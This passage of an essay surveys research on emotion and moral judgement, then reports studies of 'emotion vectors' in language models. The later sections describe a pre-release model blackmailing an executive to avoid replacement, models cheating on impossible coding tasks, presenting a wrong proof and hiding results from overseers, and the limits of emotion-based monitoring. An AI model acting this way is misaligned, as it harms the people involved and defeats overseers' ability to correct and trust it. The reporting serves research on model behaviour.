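This fits the hypothesis, but so far other explanations fit about as well. Tiago Maia and James McClelland thought the original researchers had asked players overly vague questions about what they knew. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* describes their more precise questionnaire, which they used to argue that players consciously know enough about the decks to choose well without help from the body.

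The order of the cards is another problem. In the original game, the large penalties in one of the bad decks come late, so players have to change their minds about it. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reshuffled the cards to remove this need, the patients played about as well as other people. Perhaps their difficulty is giving up a choice that used to pay. Wright and Rakow (2023), in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, report that Antoine Bechara, who devised the task with Damasio, replied that a bodily "stop signal" may make healthy people give the choice up. They also mention a group of people with schizophrenia who played the original game normally, although the most severely affected did little better than chance when the good decks kept changing. So the original game seems to require more than the ability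 to change one's mind.

In healthy people, the link between sweating and good play is weak. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 20 studies with 1,364 participants. Players with stronger warning reactions did somewhat better (correlation 0.22). The hypothesis also predicts a stronger reaction before bad decks than before good ones, but that difference was small (0.10), and publication bias probably inflates it. Wright and Rakow ran two experiments, each with 36 people, in which the better of two options changed without notice. Participants learned to choose well at first and partly adapted to the changes, but their sweating before a choice did not reliably predict good choices. With so few participants, the experiments could have missed a modest effect.

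The evidence that bodily signals guide our choices is therefore thin, but emotion might guide them in some other way. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, a review that rejects the bodily part of the theory, points out that in Damasio's sequence the brain evaluates a reward or punishment before the body reacts. The brain may therefore be able to use that evaluation directly. A short program that tries all four decks and keeps a running average of what each has paid would also learn to avoid A and B.

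The gambling task also doesn't test moral decisions, because players risk only their own winnings. A swindler may learn quickly from his own losses without learning anything from the losses of other people.

### Does compassion produce unselfish help?

Experiments on compassion bear more directly on moral decisions. The psychologist Daniel Batson has spent decades studying empathic concern, which he defines in the National Humanities Center's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (2009) as emotion felt for someone in need, such as sympathy or tenderness. This emotion need not match what the other person feels.

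An egoist can say that compassionate people help because seeing someone suffer is unpleasant and helping puts a stop to it. Batson tested this explanation by giving some people an easier way to end their discomfort. In an experiment published in 1981, participants watched a young woman called Elaine apparently receiving electric shocks, and each could offer to take her place. Some would have to go on watching if they refused, while others could soon leave. If people help only to relieve their own distress, those who could soon leave should do so instead of taking her place.

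According to Themantic Education's *Key Theory & Studies* (2023), only 18% of the low-empathy participants who could easily leave took Elaine's place, compared with 91% of the high-empathy participants. In-Mind's *Altruism* reports that more than half a dozen experiments using the same logic have had consistent results. The helpers may well have felt better afterwards, but Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, define altruism by its ultimate goal, so if that goal is Elaine's welfare, the helper's relief is a by-product.

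Making escape easy rules out only one selfish motive. People might also help because they are afraid of looking heartless, or because empathy makes them feel at one with the victim, so that they are in a sense helping themselves. The second possibility revives the old complaint about Schopenhauer's account of identification. *Does Empathy Promote Helping by Activating Altruistic Motivation or Concern About Social Evaluation?* repeats a 1986 experiment on the fear of looking selfish, this time with 280 undergraduates. Those who felt more empathy helped more, but asking people to imagine the victim's feelings did not significantly increase helping. Compassion probably still leads to unselfish help sometimes, but it is less certain how reliably people can make themselves feel it.

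Batson thinks there are unselfish motives besides compassion. *Four Motives for Community Involvement* (Batson, Ahmad and Tsang, 2002) lists egoism, altruism, concern for a group, and "principlism", whose ultimate goal is to uphold a moral principle. Under this classification, someone can keep a promise simply because it is right, whereas Schopenhauer had to call such a person an egoist.

### When compassion is unfair

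Batson made participants feel more or less for Elaine by telling them that her values and interests were like or unlike their own. This is rather worrying, because Elaine's shocks hurt just as much whether or not she resembles the participants.

Batson et al. (1995), in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism*, tested whether compassion could make people act unfairly. In one experiment, participants learned about Sheri Summers, a seriously ill child on a charity's waiting list. They could move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children with a stronger claim. Participants were more likely to move her if the researchers had led them to feel empathy for her. In the other experiment, people who favoured someone out of empathy agreed with everyone else that this was less fair. Compassion had given them a second aim, which they put ahead of fairness, but it hadn't changed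 their idea of what was fair.

Schopenhauer's answer to this kind of partiality was that a just person stores compassion in principles and acts on those. This is sensible, but here the participants already had the principle, and compassion led them to break it.

Compassion can also make people less honest. Lupoli et al. (2017) asked people to evaluate a badly written essay and give the writer feedback. Participants were more likely to tell kind lies about the essay if the researchers had made them feel compassion for the writer, or if they were compassionate by nature. Whether this is a fault depends on what the writer needs; a pupil about to send the essay to a university, for example, would be better off with the truth.

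The *identifiable victim effect* used to be the standard example of compassion going wrong. People supposedly give more to help one named person than many people described by statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) told donors about this inconsistency. The donors then gave less to the named victim and no more to the statistical victims, so total giving fell.

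The effect now looks doubtful. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records that Maier and colleagues repeated the 2007 work in 2024 and found no support for the effect. Whether the victim was identified made almost no difference to what people gave. A replication of another classic experiment on the effect tested about 2,000 Americans and also found no difference. Charities may still have reasons to put one child's face on a poster, but the effect is too doubtful to support a case against compassion. The experiment with Sheri supports that case better, though it too is an old laboratory study and would be worth repeating on a larger scale.

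### Does disgust make people judge more harshly?

If emotions distort moral judgement, the distortion should be most obvious when the emotion has nothing to do with the case. Psychologists have therefore studied *incidental* disgust, such as disgust at a bad smell in the room. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies and found that, on average, disgust made judgements harsher by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The effect disappeared when they allowed for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

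Disgusting tastes and smells had seemed to affect moral judgement most. In 2011 Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz, the philosopher who thinks that moral judgements are emotional, gave 57 people a bitter herbal drink, fruit punch or water. The participants then judged acts such as shoplifting and a man eating his dead dog. Those who had the bitter drink judged the acts more harshly than the others, by more than a standard deviation. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, repeated the experiment with 1,137 people in eleven studies and found little or no support for the original result. In one analysis the bitter drink produced harsher judgements than water, but not than fruit punch.

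Disgust doesn't seem to make people behave worse, either. *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2020) reports three repeated experiments, with 1,239 participants in all, in which disgust had no effect on unethical behaviour.

People who are easily disgusted tend to make harsher moral judgments. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2023) found a correlation of 0.23 in data from more than 72,000 people. But this could be because strict people are quicker to notice filth, as Landy and Goodwin suggest, or because a third trait, such as political conservatism, is linked to both disgust and harshness.

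So feelings unrelated to what we're judging probably corrupt our moral judgement less than many psychologists thought. This removes some of the evidence that feeling *causes* moral judgement, but it doesn't settle what relevant feelings do. Anger at a theft may well affect how we judge it, but researchers have trouble testing this, because whatever makes a theft more infuriating usually also makes it morally worse.

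### Bloom against empathy

The psychologist Paul Bloom made the best-known case against relying on affective empathy in *Against Empathy* (2016). He compares it to a spotlight because it focuses on some people and leaves out others. We feel it most readily for people who are near, attractive or like ourselves. It is also insensitive to numbers, because nobody can feel the pain of a thousand people a thousand times as strongly as the pain of one. And it can make us cruel, because sharing a victim's pain makes us want to hurt whoever caused it.

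Bloom wants to replace empathy with "rational compassion", a concern for other people's welfare guided by reasoning about how to promote it. An adult who comforts a child frightened by a small dog cares about the child but doesn't share the fear, and would be less helpful if he did. Bloom also cites the neuroscientist Tania Singer, whose group found that training people to share others' suffering made them feel worse, while training them in compassion made them feel better.

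Bloom uses the case of Sheri to show that empathy is unfair. But Batson studies concern *for* someone, which is nearer to Bloom's compassion than to his empathy. The participants could have moved Sheri up the list without feeling ill themselves. If they moved her because they cared about her, compassion is partial too, and any fairness in rational compassion has to come from the reasoning.

It may also be hard to have compassion without empathy. Batson usually gets people to care about a stranger by asking them to imagine how the stranger feels. Research has also compared people who have given an organ to a stranger with effective altruists, who use evidence to decide where their money will do the most good. The results suggest that empathy and reasoning may work together to reduce favouritism. Defenders of empathy add that people who act with feeling are likely to be more committed to what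 they do and to find it more fulfilling. Bloom could accept that last point and say that compassion provides enough feeling without empathy.

If Small and colleagues' result holds up, it is a warning for Bloom's side. Thinking about the inconsistency made donors less generous to the one victim and no more generous to the many, which suggests that reasoning can remove a bias by making us care less about some people without making us care more about others.

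Even Bloom wants to keep one emotion. He agrees with Hume that reasoning must serve some concern, and he is arguing about which concern that should be. So someone can criticize empathy without supporting decision-makers that feel nothing.

### Robots without fear, anger or pity

Susan and Michael Anderson, the machine ethicists who programmed the medication robot, argued in 2007 that emotion is often a weakness, because people get carried away and stop following their principles. They thought a machine could take account of suffering without having emotions itself. The Andersons add in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) that evolution has made people favour themselves and their own group, and that engineers can build machines without this bias. They hope people will improve by following the robots' example.

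This argument has a gap, because evolution also gave us the sympathy that restrains our selfishness. The argument also depends on how engineers build the machine. The Andersons derive their robot's principle from cases on which ethicists agree, whereas a language model learns from what all sorts of people have written and may pick up their favouritism.

Alejandro Rosas, who contributed to the same paper, hopes for a machine so free of selfishness that it would have a holy will in Kant's sense. Another contributor, the roboticist Alan Winfield, gives a reason for doubt. He and a colleague turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of code, so a machine with no greed of its own can still serve another person's greed.

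Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, object that consistency is a virtue only if we already know the right answers. A machine that is never tired or upset will also repeat its mistakes consistently. They add that some philosophers and psychologists think moral judgement needs emotion, in which case unemotional machines would not be better judges.

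In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Fear can make soldiers shoot too soon, and anger can make them take revenge. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it could hold its fire until it was sure of its target. Arkin cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians. He sees a use for some emotions, though, and has designed a model of guilt for military robots.

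Critics such as Docherty reply that soldiers also feel pity, and that pity often stops them from killing. George Orwell described an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War who ran along the top of a trench in full view, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because of the trousers. He wrote that he had come to shoot at fascists, but a man holding up his trousers is visibly a fellow creature.

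The laws of war allowed Orwell to fire. A robot that obeyed them perfectly could have killed the man without making an error, so Arkin's standard leaves out some of the good that pity does. Campaigners against autonomous weapons also warn that robots might free a dictator from the worry that his troops will refuse to fire on a crowd. Arkin's robots would refuse an unlawful order if their constraints were still in place, but Winfield's experiment suggests that an owner might easily remove those constraints.

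Nobody has counted how many killings fear and anger cause and how many pity prevents, so we can't say whether soldiers would behave better without emotions. The two sides also have different situations in mind. Arkin's argument is strongest when an army wants to obey the law but its soldiers sometimes break it. Pity matters most when the orders are wrong or the law allows unnecessary killing.

### What else could do the same work?

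Speed is the easiest of emotion's contributions for a machine to replace. People need fear partly because they reason slowly, and a computer can often finish reasoning before a nurse has time to feel afraid. Persistence is almost as easy to replace. A care robot can call the doctor every five minutes all night, though it will need some way to tell when it is calling too often.

Machines can also learn from harm without guilt, since engineers already train them by penalising bad results. But this teaches them only about harms that somebody has arranged to measure. A nurse may lie awake because she spoke sharply to a frightened man, although no form would record it. A language model could recognise from its training text that this was unkind. To learn from the incident as she does, it would also need to record what it had done and use that record to change its behaviour.

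Attention is even harder to build into a machine. Seeamber and Badea (2023), in *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent*, think that a lack of feeling might reduce bias, but also suggest that engineers could give a machine a kind of "cognitive emotion" by attaching weights to values such as human life. These weights would determine how much a life counts once the machine has recognised that one is at stake, but they wouldn't help it recognise this. Moor's database of human needs would help with that, though it is unlikely to include a detail like the trousers. A current language model could probably explain why the trousers matter, but it is unclear whether it would give them any weight against a lawful order, and an army might not want a weapon that did.

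Showing commitment seems most closely tied to feeling. Engineers can make a robot's voice shake whenever they like, so a shaking voice is no evidence of commitment. They can instead offer test results, records of past decisions and a look at the machine's internal workings, the last of which no nurse could provide. A patient may be able to predict what the robot will do better from this evidence than from tears. But many patients also want somebody to care what happens to them, and a machine that feels nothing could only deceive them into believing that it cares.

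## Can machines have emotions, or states that do the work of emotions?

If machines could have emotions, engineers would not need substitutes for them. The second premise of the argument from emotion, in the strong form that the conclusion needs, is that machines cannot have emotions. Whether this is true depends partly on what an emotion is, and philosophers and psychologists still disagree about that.

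### Feelings, judgements or functions

Suppose a woman discovers that a colleague has taken the credit for her work. Her heart pounds, she thinks he has wronged her, and she wants to confront him. William James argued in 1884 that an emotion such as her anger is the feeling of bodily changes as they happen. The changes come before the emotion, and if we imagine her anger without them, only a cold thought about the colleague remains. On this theory, a machine that feels nothing has no emotions. Putting sensors in a robot's motors would not give it emotions unless it felt what the sensors registered.

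The philosopher Martha Nussbaum holds that emotions are judgements of value. Vaidya reports that, for Nussbaum, anger requires the beliefs that someone has damaged me or a person close to me, that the damage is serious and deliberate, and that punishment would be right. If the woman learns that a clerk left her name off by mistake, we expect her anger at the colleague to fade. Nussbaum also says she would have no reason to doubt her own grief even if her pulse had never risen above sixty. On this theory, a machine that could make such judgements might have emotions. But Nussbaum thinks the judgements concern what matters to a person's own flourishing, so something would have to be at stake for the machine.

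On a third view, an emotion is whatever does a certain job. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) name two parts of the job: interpreting a situation as threatening, unfair or promising, and then reorganising attention, speed of decision and readiness to act. They say a machine's lack of facial expressions, bodily arousal or even conscious feeling would not rule out its having emotions.

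### Anger without angry feelings

Vaidya argues that we can't rule out emotions in machines, even those with no organic parts, merely because they have no feelings. The argument is about anger and relies on people's ability to regulate their emotions. Carlos, for example, has practised breathing exercises for years. When somebody harms him, he can slow his heart and let the angry feeling fade almost to nothing, while still judging that the person wronged him. He may act on that judgement the following week. Vaidya thinks Carlos is angry throughout. If so, neither the feeling nor the bodily tension is essential to anger, and a machine that made the right judgement could be angry too.

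One objection is that Carlos goes through a series of different angers as he calms down, each with its own feeling. Vaidya replies that every small drop in his heart rate would then produce a new kind of anger, even if Carlos noticed no difference. That seems right, but a critic can object more simply that Carlos has stopped being angry and now just believes he was wronged. People do say "I'm not angry any more, but you shouldn't have done it." Vaidya points out that Carlos still has a reason to act. The critic can agree, because a belief that someone wronged you is a reason to act whether or not it is anger.

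Another problem for the theory is that people can be afraid on a bridge they know to be safe. Vaidya says they have a fear-like feeling but not the emotion of fear, since they judge that there is no danger. Few people who have frozen on such a bridge will accept that they were not afraid.

Carlos has felt anger many times before, so even if he is now angry without feeling it, his case shows at most that one episode of anger can lack the feeling. That is little evidence about a being that has never felt anything. Still, the usual inference from "no feelings" to "no emotions" assumes a disputed theory of emotion, which is all Vaidya needs to show.

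On Vaidya's account, the argument doesn't extend to rage, sympathy, empathy or compassion, because these require a feeling. A machine could then be angry at an injustice but unable to feel compassion for the victim, so the argument doesn't show that a machine could meet Schopenhauer's standard.

### Does emotion need a living body?

Sharkey holds that robots cannot have moral emotions because these grew out of how mammals care for their own bodies and their young. Danaher asks what the necessary connection between biology and emotion is supposed to be. Living things are complicated biochemical machines, and Danaher compares Sharkey's view to the old belief in an *élan vital*, a special force that separated living things from everything else.

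This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that living matter contains a special ingredient. But Sharkey's view can also rest on what a living body does. An animal dies unless it keeps its temperature, water and blood sugar within narrow limits, so almost everything that happens to it is good or bad for it. Fear and distress help it stay alive. But if bodies matter for this reason, engineers might build a machine that is vulnerable in the same way.

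Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, the neurologist who studied Elliot, proposed such a machine in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps its internal conditions within the range it needs to survive. Most robots have hard shells and no stake in their own condition. Man and Damasio suggested building robots from soft materials with sensors spread through them, so that a robot would detect a cut or a squeeze and have to keep itself intact. Its signals about its own condition would be something like feelings. They also suggested linking these signals to the feelings of others, so that the robot would register another's distress as bad for itself.

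Their proposal meets Nussbaum's requirement that something be at stake, but it doesn't settle whether the robot would feel anything. A phone warns its owner when the battery is low and switches itself off when it overheats, and hardly anyone thinks it suffers. The proposal also has a moral drawback. Arkin expected military robots to behave better than soldiers because the robots have no need to protect themselves. A robot that had to keep itself intact would have something like what Schopenhauer calls egoism, and would need compassion to restrain it.

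### Emotions by design

Engineers have tried to give machines emotions by simpler means. In *Affective Computing* (1997), the computer scientist Rosalind Picard argued that computers should be able to recognise and express emotions, and perhaps have some of their own. She was partly influenced by Damasio's work on patients like Elliot. Most later research was about recognising emotions, such as detecting frustration in a caller's voice, and expressing them, and a program can do both without being in any emotional state.

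Arkin's model of guilt gives the robot a very simple internal state, a number that stands for guilt. After the robot uses a weapon, its software compares the harm done with the harm it had estimated beforehand, and raises the number if the harm was worse. When the number passes a threshold, the software disables the robot's more destructive weapons, and if the number keeps rising, the software eventually disables them all. The number cannot fall during a mission, and people have to review what happened before they reset it.

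Arkin's robot has rough counterparts of the appraisal involved in guilt and of guilt's effect on action, and the design could save lives. But a person who feels guilty may also apologise, help the wounded or come to see a whole policy as wrong, while the robot only becomes less able to shoot. A fuse protects a house from faulty wiring in much the same way, without feeling remorse.

In their 2025 survey *Artificial Emotion*, Yupei Li and colleagues distinguish recognising and imitating human emotions from having internal states that work like emotions. They find early signs of such states in AI systems but no clear framework for building them. The best evidence since then comes from language models, which nobody designed to have emotions.

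### Emotion vectors in Claude

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They begin with a reason to expect something like emotion in such a system. A language model first learns to predict text that people have written, and an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so representing what the writer or character is feeling helps the model predict what comes next. Further training then teaches the model to play an assistant, and it may use the same representations for that character.

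To find them, the researchers chose 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had Claude write short stories in which a character experiences each one. Claude wrote twelve stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, or about 205,000 in all. The researchers then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity as long lists of numbers. They averaged the activity over each story, leaving out the first fifty or so words, where the emotion might not yet be clear. For each emotion, they averaged the results across its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. The result is an *emotion vector*, the pattern that distinguishes stories about one emotion, such as fear, from the rest. Finally, they removed patterns that were also common in emotionally neutral text.

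A vector like this might only detect emotional vocabulary, so the researchers tested messages that differed only in one number. In one test, a user says he feels great after taking some Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The vector for "terrified" was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000, although the user sounded just as cheerful. The model was evidently responding to the danger, not the wording.

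The researchers next tested whether the vectors affect what the model prefers. They asked it to choose between activities in pairs drawn from a set of 64, and gave each activity an Elo score, a rating used to rank chess players by their results. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high, and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low.

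That is only a correlation, so the researchers also *steered* the model by adding a vector to its internal activity while it read about half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after the first change and about 15% after the second. Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering closely matched the original correlation (0.85). These are stated preferences, so they don't show what the model would do.

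The blackmail experiments bear more directly on conduct. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes one of the scenarios. The model plays an email assistant at a fictional company and learns from the emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios, though the released version rarely does. The "desperate" vector spiked as the early version reasoned about how little time it had and decided to blackmail the executive. Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and adding the "calm" vector made it less common. Goldenberg and Gross give the range of blackmail rates as 0% to 72%.

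Other vectors had effects that would make sense in a person. Weakening the "nervous" vector made blackmail more frequent, as if the model had lost its hesitation. Adding a moderate amount of "angry" did too, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

The same pattern appeared in programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly. In one, it had to add up a list of numbers faster than any correct program could. The "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered a trick that would pass the tests without solving the problem, and fell once the trick had worked. In a set of similar tasks, steering with "desperate" increased cheating and steering with "calm" reduced it. Weakening "calm" filled the model's text with outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just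 as much, but the text was sometimes composed. Frank thought human emotions are useful to others because they are hard to hide, but in those cases a state that affected the model's honesty did not show in its text.

In a person, desperation usually lasts for a while and affects how they respond to other things. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors represent whatever emotion is relevant to the words the model is processing, and do not by themselves track a lasting mood. They reflect the user's fear when Claude reads a frightened user's message, and a character's emotions when it writes a story. Claude can look back over the conversation to work out which emotions were present earlier, so it may keep track of an emotional state that way. This is closer to inferring a mood from a record than to remaining in one.

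Sofroniew and colleagues call these states "functional emotions" and stress that they "do not imply that LLMs have any subjective experience of emotions". They add that the mechanisms behind these states may be quite different from those in the human brain.

### Do other models have emotion vectors?

In Claude, the vectors differ mainly in how pleasant the emotion is (*valence*), and then in how intense it is (*arousal*). Both correlate with human ratings of emotion words, at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. Several groups have since looked for the same patterns in other models. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports similar correlations for valence in two smaller models with publicly available weights (0.76 and 0.83). The correlations for arousal were lower and less consistent, at 0.21 with stories written by one of the models and 0.45 with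 stories written by the other.

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed Anthropic's procedure most closely. Hollowell tested the *base* version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained as an assistant. Valence again matched human ratings (0.72), and the emotions fell into similar families. Arousal matched too, but only when the analysis included all 171 emotions and used the later stages of processing, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. Much of the structure was already present in the fixed values that represent each word before the model processes any text, so it may come largely from how people use emotion words. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, found nearly the same relations among 21 emotions in five small models and leaves the cause open.

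These studies show that models other than Claude also have emotion vectors. But neither van der Ben and colleagues nor Hollowell tried steering, so they have not replicated the more important finding that the vectors change what a model does.

A few smaller experiments did intervene on models' emotional patterns. Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, removed these patterns from two small models and asked them whether tweets were positive or negative. The models lost 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more accuracy than when the researchers removed random patterns of matching size. With sentences from film reviews, the difference was too small to be sure of. Glover (2026), in *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge*, borrowed Damasio's idea of somatic markers. Glover stored the emotional pattern a small model had shown during one experience and partly restored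 it when the model met a similar situation. The model's threat ratings then rose more steeply as situations became more similar than they did without any memory. So a trace of an earlier emotional state can guide a later judgement even in a system with no body, though the experiment used one small model and measured only its ratings.

### Emotions, or only concepts and situations?

Goldenberg and Gross think that Anthropic found concepts of emotions and mistook them for emotions. A historian of the French Revolution can use the concept of terror without being afraid. They also point out that brain-imaging studies have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion, whereas each of Claude's vectors is a single fixed pattern, as one would expect of a word's meaning. This second point is weak because the researchers made each vector by averaging across 1,200 stories, and an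 average is a single pattern even if the individual cases vary widely.

The historian's concept also differs from Claude's vectors in its effects. Thinking about terror doesn't make the historian run away, but strengthening the "desperate" vector made Claude more likely to blackmail and cheat. Sofroniew and colleagues call the result functional emotion because the vectors are concepts that also affect conduct.

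Goldenberg and Gross reply that many things affect what a model writes, but an emotion has to reorganise how it thinks. Fear narrows a person's attention and speeds up decisions for as long as the danger lasts. They see nothing like this in Claude, because each pass through the network has a fixed structure. That may be too strong, since the parts of the text that the network draws on still vary with the input. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) also discusses tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which showed that emotion vectors can change how long a model deliberates before it acts. Goldenberg and Gross's point about duration is harder to answer, given what Sofroniew and colleagues found about mood.

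Peiris suggests that the vectors track types of situation, and that they look emotional only because people describe situations in emotional language. The vector Anthropic calls desperation might just represent an agent running out of options. In the tests of Mythos Preview, pleasant emotions made destructive actions more common and unpleasant ones made them less common, whereas desperation seemed to accompany cheating. Strengthening "perfectionist", which is a personality trait, had the same effect as strengthening "paranoia". Peiris thinks a single mechanism, in which the model does what usually follows in that type of situation, explains these results better than a set of emotions with opposing effects.

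In another episode, the model was working on a proof that could not succeed. The "desperate" vector rose until the model settled on a trivial workaround, and then "hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris finds this odd for an emotion, since the model had achieved nothing. But human emotions depend on how things seem to the person who has them, which is why students often feel satisfied with wrong proofs. The model's proof may also have seemed good enough to the model.

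The two explanations may not compete. On the view that emotions interpret situations, a desperate person partly represents themselves as running out of options when something important is at stake. Mixed effects are also unsurprising, since nervousness and desperation are both unpleasant, but nervousness restrains people while desperation drives them on.

Peiris's question still matters in practice, because companies may want to monitor emotion vectors for signs of dangerous behaviour. In some tests Mythos Preview hid what it had done, for example by widening a margin of error so that its result would not look suspicious. Anthropic's published analysis of these episodes used other tools, and Peiris proposes checking the emotion vectors as well. If they stayed flat while the model was deceiving people, monitoring for desperation would miss this kind of deception.

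### Can things go well or badly for a model?

A model might represent emotions and act on them even if nothing is good or bad for it. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, looked for something more basic than particular emotions. They rewarded and punished several language models for their moves in a maze that had no emotional associations, and extracted the patterns associated with reward and punishment. They then used these patterns to steer the models in unrelated tasks. The punishment pattern made the models describe themselves negatively, refuse requests, express doubt and repeatedly go back over their work. The reward pattern did the opposite. Both patterns had similar effects in models that had never seen the maze, so the training had made use of something the models already had. Han and colleagues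 call it *functional welfare*, meaning the model's own estimate of how well it is achieving its goals.

*AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports that models treat some things as good for them and others as bad. Abuse lowers its measures of wellbeing, kindness raises them, and models try to end bad experiences when they can. Neither study claims that the models experience anything, but both suggest that language models have a functional version of the stake that Man and Damasio wanted to build into robots, although failing in a maze does not physically endanger a model.

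A model's emotional behaviour also depends heavily on its training. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, gave models impossible number puzzles and kept telling them their answers were wrong. Google's Gemma 27B produced strong expressions of frustration or despair in more than 70% of the longest conversations, whereas models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families did so less than 1% of the time. Gemma's average frustration score rose from 1.5 to 5.5 out of 10 over eight turns, so something like a mood can build up over a conversation, whatever the mechanism. The base versions of three model families were about equally prone to distress, which suggests that later training made the difference. Soligo and colleagues then retrained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated answers. This reduced highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3% across their tests and also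 weakened the signs of negative emotion inside the model.

### Is any of this compassion?

Anthropic's researchers extracted a vector for each of 171 emotion words, including "compassionate", "sympathetic" and "kind". This shows only that Claude represents compassion, as it must to write a believable story about a nurse.

The "loving" vector looks more promising. Sofroniew and colleagues found that its activity rose between the end of a user's message and the start of Claude's reply in every case they tried, including one in which the user was ignoring chest pains. When someone is frightened, Claude seems to prepare a warm reply rather than a frightened one, which is closer to Batson's empathic concern than to sharing the person's fear. But the vector's activity also rose when a user was delighted to learn that honey keeps for 3,000 years, so it may reflect no more than friendliness, whereas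 Schopenhauer's compassion is a response to suffering.

The "angry" vector is a better example of a moral emotion. It was active throughout Claude's reasoning when a user asked for help increasing engagement among young, poorer customers who spent heavily. This might be relevant to Prinz's account, which bases moral judgement on anger and guilt. Schopenhauer would ask whether the model was moved by what would happen to the customers.

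Claude uses the same "desperate" vector to represent a user's desperation and its own situation. But we still lack evidence that another's suffering directly motivates it, as Schopenhauer's definition of compassion requires. Researchers could look for this by putting a model in a situation where helping someone would mean failing at its own task and nobody would be likely to find out whether it helped, and then weakening the "compassionate" vector. If the model stopped helping people in distress but otherwise behaved as before, that would be good evidence of functional compassion. Researchers could also test whether a user's distress lowers the model's functional welfare, and whether this makes it help.

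Even a model that passed both tests might feel nothing. Vaidya would then say it had no compassion, because compassion is essentially a feeling. Nussbaum's theory leaves more room for machine compassion, because she treats compassion, too, as a judgement, roughly that someone is suffering badly and undeservedly and that this matters to one's own flourishing. Schopenhauer would side with Vaidya, since *Mitleid* literally means "suffering with", and a model can't suffer with a patient if it can't suffer at all.

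It is also unclear whether the compassion would belong to the model or to the assistant, the character it plays. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor who gets inside a character's head, and an actor can play a kind doctor without being kind. But unlike a doctor in a play, the assistant can affect real people. It can send a message to a real doctor, and whatever makes the character kind would then help a patient.

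Schopenhauer thought that a person's character never changes, so a compassionate person will stay compassionate. Nobody could count on that in a machine, because training can change how it behaves. Training on 280 pairs of examples removed most of the despair from the language model Gemma, and a company might be able to remove a model's compassion just as easily.

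## Is a machine that acts well without feeling a moral agent?

People already ask language models for moral advice and comfort, whether or not the models have anything like compassion. In several recent studies, readers rated the models' answers at least as highly as those of human experts.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compares advice from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' letters in the New York Times column The Ethicist. The researchers gave GPT-4 twenty dilemmas from the column to answer, along with one of Appiah's replies so that the style would match. In a pilot study, 187 people, including business students and a small panel of clergy and academics, judged the answers without knowing who wrote them. Those who rated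 answers one at a time found the two sources about equally useful. Those who compared them in pairs chose GPT-4's answer 57% of the time.

The main experiment had 642 participants. One group saw only the letters, and said they would rather ask an AI than a human expert in 27.4% of cases. A second group read both answers with labels and found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases. A third group read them without labels and preferred the AI's in 53.7%. The first group answered a slightly different question, so the wording may explain part of the gap between its figure and the others. The comparison between the second and third groups is more reliable, and suggests that the label lowered GPT-4's result by about seven percentage points.

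Models also do well at expressing sympathy. In Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, 556 people in four experiments read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from a person and one from GPT-4. They rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate, even when the human replies came from trained volunteers at a Toronto crisis line and when labels identified the source of each reply. But the volunteers normally help people by telephone, and the raters were judging replies to other people's experiences, not their own.

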